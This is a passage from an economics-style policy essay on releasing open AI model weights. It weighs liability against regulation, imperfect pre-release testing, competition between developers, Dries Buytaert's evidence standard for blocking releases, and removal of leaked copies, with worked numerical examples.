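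Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises a paper by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that slowing the adoption of AI doesn't make sense because some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until people use the technology. It adds that this argument is weaker if the rollout can't be reversed, as it can't with published weights.

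A hosted release lets the developer see what real users do with the model before releasing the weights, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. But hosted use gives little indication of what strangers will do once they can retrain the weights.

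### Regulation before harm and liability after it

If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, they would have good reason to delay release when that was best for everyone. A government could then leave the decision to them and let the courts deal with mistakes. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) examines when this works and when the government should set safety requirements in advance.

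The advantage of liability is that the people who create a risk usually know more about it than a regulator does. Its weakness is that they may escape a lawsuit, or be unable to pay if they lose one. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a working-paper version of the analysis, Shavell shows that a person or company facing liability responds only to

*q* × min(*H*, *A*)

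where *H* is the harm, *A* is what the company owns and *q* is the chance that someone sues it after the harm occurs. Suppose a developer with assets of $500 million publishes a model that causes harm of $20 billion, and there is an even chance of a successful suit. The developer expects to pay $250 million, so it takes account of just over 1 per cent of the harm. If the harm is $10 million, it expects to pay $5 million, or half.

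Lawyers describe a defendant as "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals may be judgment proof. Open weights probably lower *q* too. A criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so the victim may never find out which model he used. If he used a modified version, the developer can blame whoever modified it.

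Regulation avoids these difficulties, but Shavell's regulator can't see each company's risk and therefore sets one standard for all of them. As a result, low-risk companies have to take too much care and high-risk ones take too little. A licensing rule based on the amount of computing used in training would have the same problem.

Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. The government can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because fear of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than the minimum. But if companies expect to escape most of the cost of any harm they cause, liability adds nothing and the government has to rely entirely on regulation.

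For open-weight models, this suggests relying on different methods for different harms. Liability might be enough for ordinary faults in a product that a solvent company builds on a model, because the victim knows whom to sue. It is much less useful for a pandemic, which could bankrupt any developer and leave no proof of which model had helped cause it. Shavell likewise concludes in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that governments should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

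Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites research that found medical implant patenting fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability law. A developer that feared unlimited claims over its published weights might stop publishing harmless models too.

### Where the assumptions fail

The two-month test in the example never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Safe models that pass then add 405 to the expected value, and dangerous models that pass subtract 45 if removals prevent no harm. The total is 360, less than the 400 from immediate release. Compared with a perfect test, false alarms and missed dangers each lower the expected value by 45. False alarms matter this much despite their lower rate because nine models in ten are safe.

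Missed dangers matter more when the possible loss is larger. If the disaster would cause a loss of 20,000 instead of 2,000, releasing immediately is worth −1,400 and testing first with the same imperfect test is worth −180. Never publishing is worth zero, so the developer should keep the weights private unless it has a test that catches about four dangerous models in five. A weak test can therefore be a reason to skip testing when the possible loss is small, but a reason not to publish at all when it is large.

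The calculations also cover one developer at a time. Özcan and colleagues give a 2025 example of how another company can undo the benefit of that developer's caution. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or similar weapons. DeepSeek released an updated version of its open-weight R1 with few restrictions, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best, because those benchmarks didn't measure weapons-related skills and Anthropic hadn't published its thresholds.

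If five developers have equivalent models and each has a 90 per cent chance of withholding, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. Each may also expect another to publish anyway, set *M* to zero, conclude that its own restraint achieves nothing, and publish. All five can reason correctly and still lose the 160 they would have gained if all had withheld. This is a good argument for a common rule, and a reason to distrust a developer that justifies a release by pointing to its competitors.

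Finally, the share *s* of harm that suppression prevents can be much smaller than the share of users it stops, especially when a single determined person can cause a disaster. Suppose ten people want to use a model for a biological attack. Nine have little skill and a 0.1 per cent chance each of succeeding, while the tenth is a trained biologist with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5.9 per cent. If removal stops all nine amateurs, it stops 90 per cent of the would-be attackers but only lowers the chance of a successful attack to 5 per cent, so *s* is about 0.15.

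Removals tend to stop the least dangerous people, which makes them less useful than if they stopped attackers at random. Stopping nine out of ten attackers at random would reduce the chance of an attack by about 90 per cent on average.

For attacks of this kind, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments guard the weights of the most dangerous models much as they guard weapons secrets. It argues that states can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so the only reliable course is to limit what they can do. Once somebody publishes instructions for a biological weapon, others can use them indefinitely. In the first calculation, *M* is then the time for which everyone else keeps equivalent information private, which could be many years.

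### Buytaert's demand for extraordinary evidence

Numbers like these can justify almost any restriction if someone assumes a large enough disaster. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, wants a stricter standard. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on his site dri.es, he proposes that a government should block a release only when it has clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

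- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely move access to another country or another channel?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse. Even for harm on that scale, he would block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent the danger in time. He accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible, and calls this the best argument for restricting them. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed his threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

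Buytaert would otherwise allow publication and put duties on whoever controls each later step. Developers would test their models, hubs would check where files came from and whether anyone had tampered with them, and companies building products would limit what the model could do without a person's approval. He compares this to road safety, where the government sets standards for cars, licenses drivers and can punish a bar that serves a drunk customer.

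His second question is a useful check on the first calculation because it tests whether *M* is greater than zero. His first is harder to apply than it looks, because a closed model may have the same dangerous knowledge as an open one but refuse to share it. Someone who counts the closed model as an equal substitute will underestimate what the open release adds.

In the main reply to Buytaert's demand for clear evidence, Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. This doesn't fully answer Buytaert, who asks for clear evidence of danger, not an actual catastrophe. A pre-release test in which a model guided amateurs through making a pathogen might satisfy him. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

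The second worked example gives some idea of how much evidence a government should need. The table shows how likely a disaster has to be before each restriction is better than immediate release. It assumes that the test is perfect and that removals don't help.

| Restriction | Possible loss of 2,000 | Possible loss of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-month delay for testing | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Permanent block | 30% | 3% |

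A permanent block needs much better evidence than a short delay does, so Buytaert is right to treat it as a last resort. But if the possible harm is catastrophic, a permanent block can be justified even when that harm is unlikely. A government that acted only when it was nearly certain of catastrophe would let through many releases whose expected harm far exceeded their benefit.

Buytaert's defenders could answer that officials will exaggerate the danger, since they can't know whether the chance is 3 per cent or 0.03 per cent. That difficulty is real, and it favours short, fixed delays in which testers can improve the estimate. But a government that allows the release is also guessing at the chance, so the uncertainty is no reason to ignore the risk.

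He also objects that rules only the largest companies could satisfy would protect those companies from competition without necessarily making anyone safer, and would leave other organisations dependent on a few suppliers. The calculations leave out both effects, which could last much longer than *M* months. A government could reduce them by paying for the tests itself and exempting models well below the danger level, but it couldn't remove them altogether, because the most capable models would still be available only from their developers.

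### Using both

A developer or government can use both strategies, but withholding has to come first. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later and then remove copies, but it can't go back to withholding weights it has already published.

Suppression is most useful as a backup when someone steals or leaks withheld weights. Lawful users can still use the hosted model, so they lose little when the stolen copies are removed. Suppressing a leaked model is therefore close to the case with no lawful use, where removing a fifth of the harm gained 80, even though suppressing the same general model after an open release lost 112. The developer can prepare for a leak by giving hubs and hosts the hashes of its files.

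Withholding weights can also reduce the harm they cause once they come out. If defenders used a four-month delay to fix the flaws behind half the expected attacks, *h* would fall from 100 to 50 in the first example. Publishing the model would then do slightly more good than harm, since the benefit is 60.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this kind of head start. It compares releasing each new model to everyone at once with releasing it to defenders first, so that attackers stay one generation behind. When both sides get every model together, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Claude Mythos Preview, yet defenders' overall welfare barely changes. Their welfare depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on how capable the models are. The paper's estimates of what each model can do come from an "LLM-Delphi panel", apparently language models acting as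 human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

Tests and removals are partial substitutes. In the second example, removals that prevent 20 per cent of the loss are worth 40 if nobody tests the model first. If a test with no false alarms has already caught 70 per cent of the dangerous models, the same removals are worth only 12. A government with good tests therefore has less reason to spend heavily on policing hubs.

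Removals can make the outcome worse if developers rely on them. Suppose that in the second example the developer gets all the benefit of release but would bear only 90 per cent of the loss. Without removals, it values immediate release at 600 − 180 = 420 and testing at 450, so it tests. Now suppose that hubs promise removals that would prevent 20 per cent of any loss, and that they keep the promise. The developer now values immediate release at 600 − 144 = 456, so it skips the test. But immediate release is worth only 440 to the public, which is less than testing would have been worth.

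A developer that overestimates how much removals will help will make a larger mistake. If it expects them to prevent half the loss but they prevent only a tenth, it will release the model untested, which is worth 420 to the public, when testing would have been worth 450. A developer that bears less than three quarters of the loss will skip the test even without removals, so the remedy for such a company is compulsory testing.

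No study seems to have checked whether developers think this way, and most probably give little thought to removals when they decide to publish. The risk would grow if a government presented takedown powers as an alternative to testing. One safeguard is to assume removals would prevent nothing when deciding whether to publish, but to prepare them anyway. This rule would sometimes delay a model unnecessarily. If removals could prevent half the loss, waiting would leave the public worse off by 50. But removals are least likely to be that effective against the skilled attackers who could cause the largest losses.
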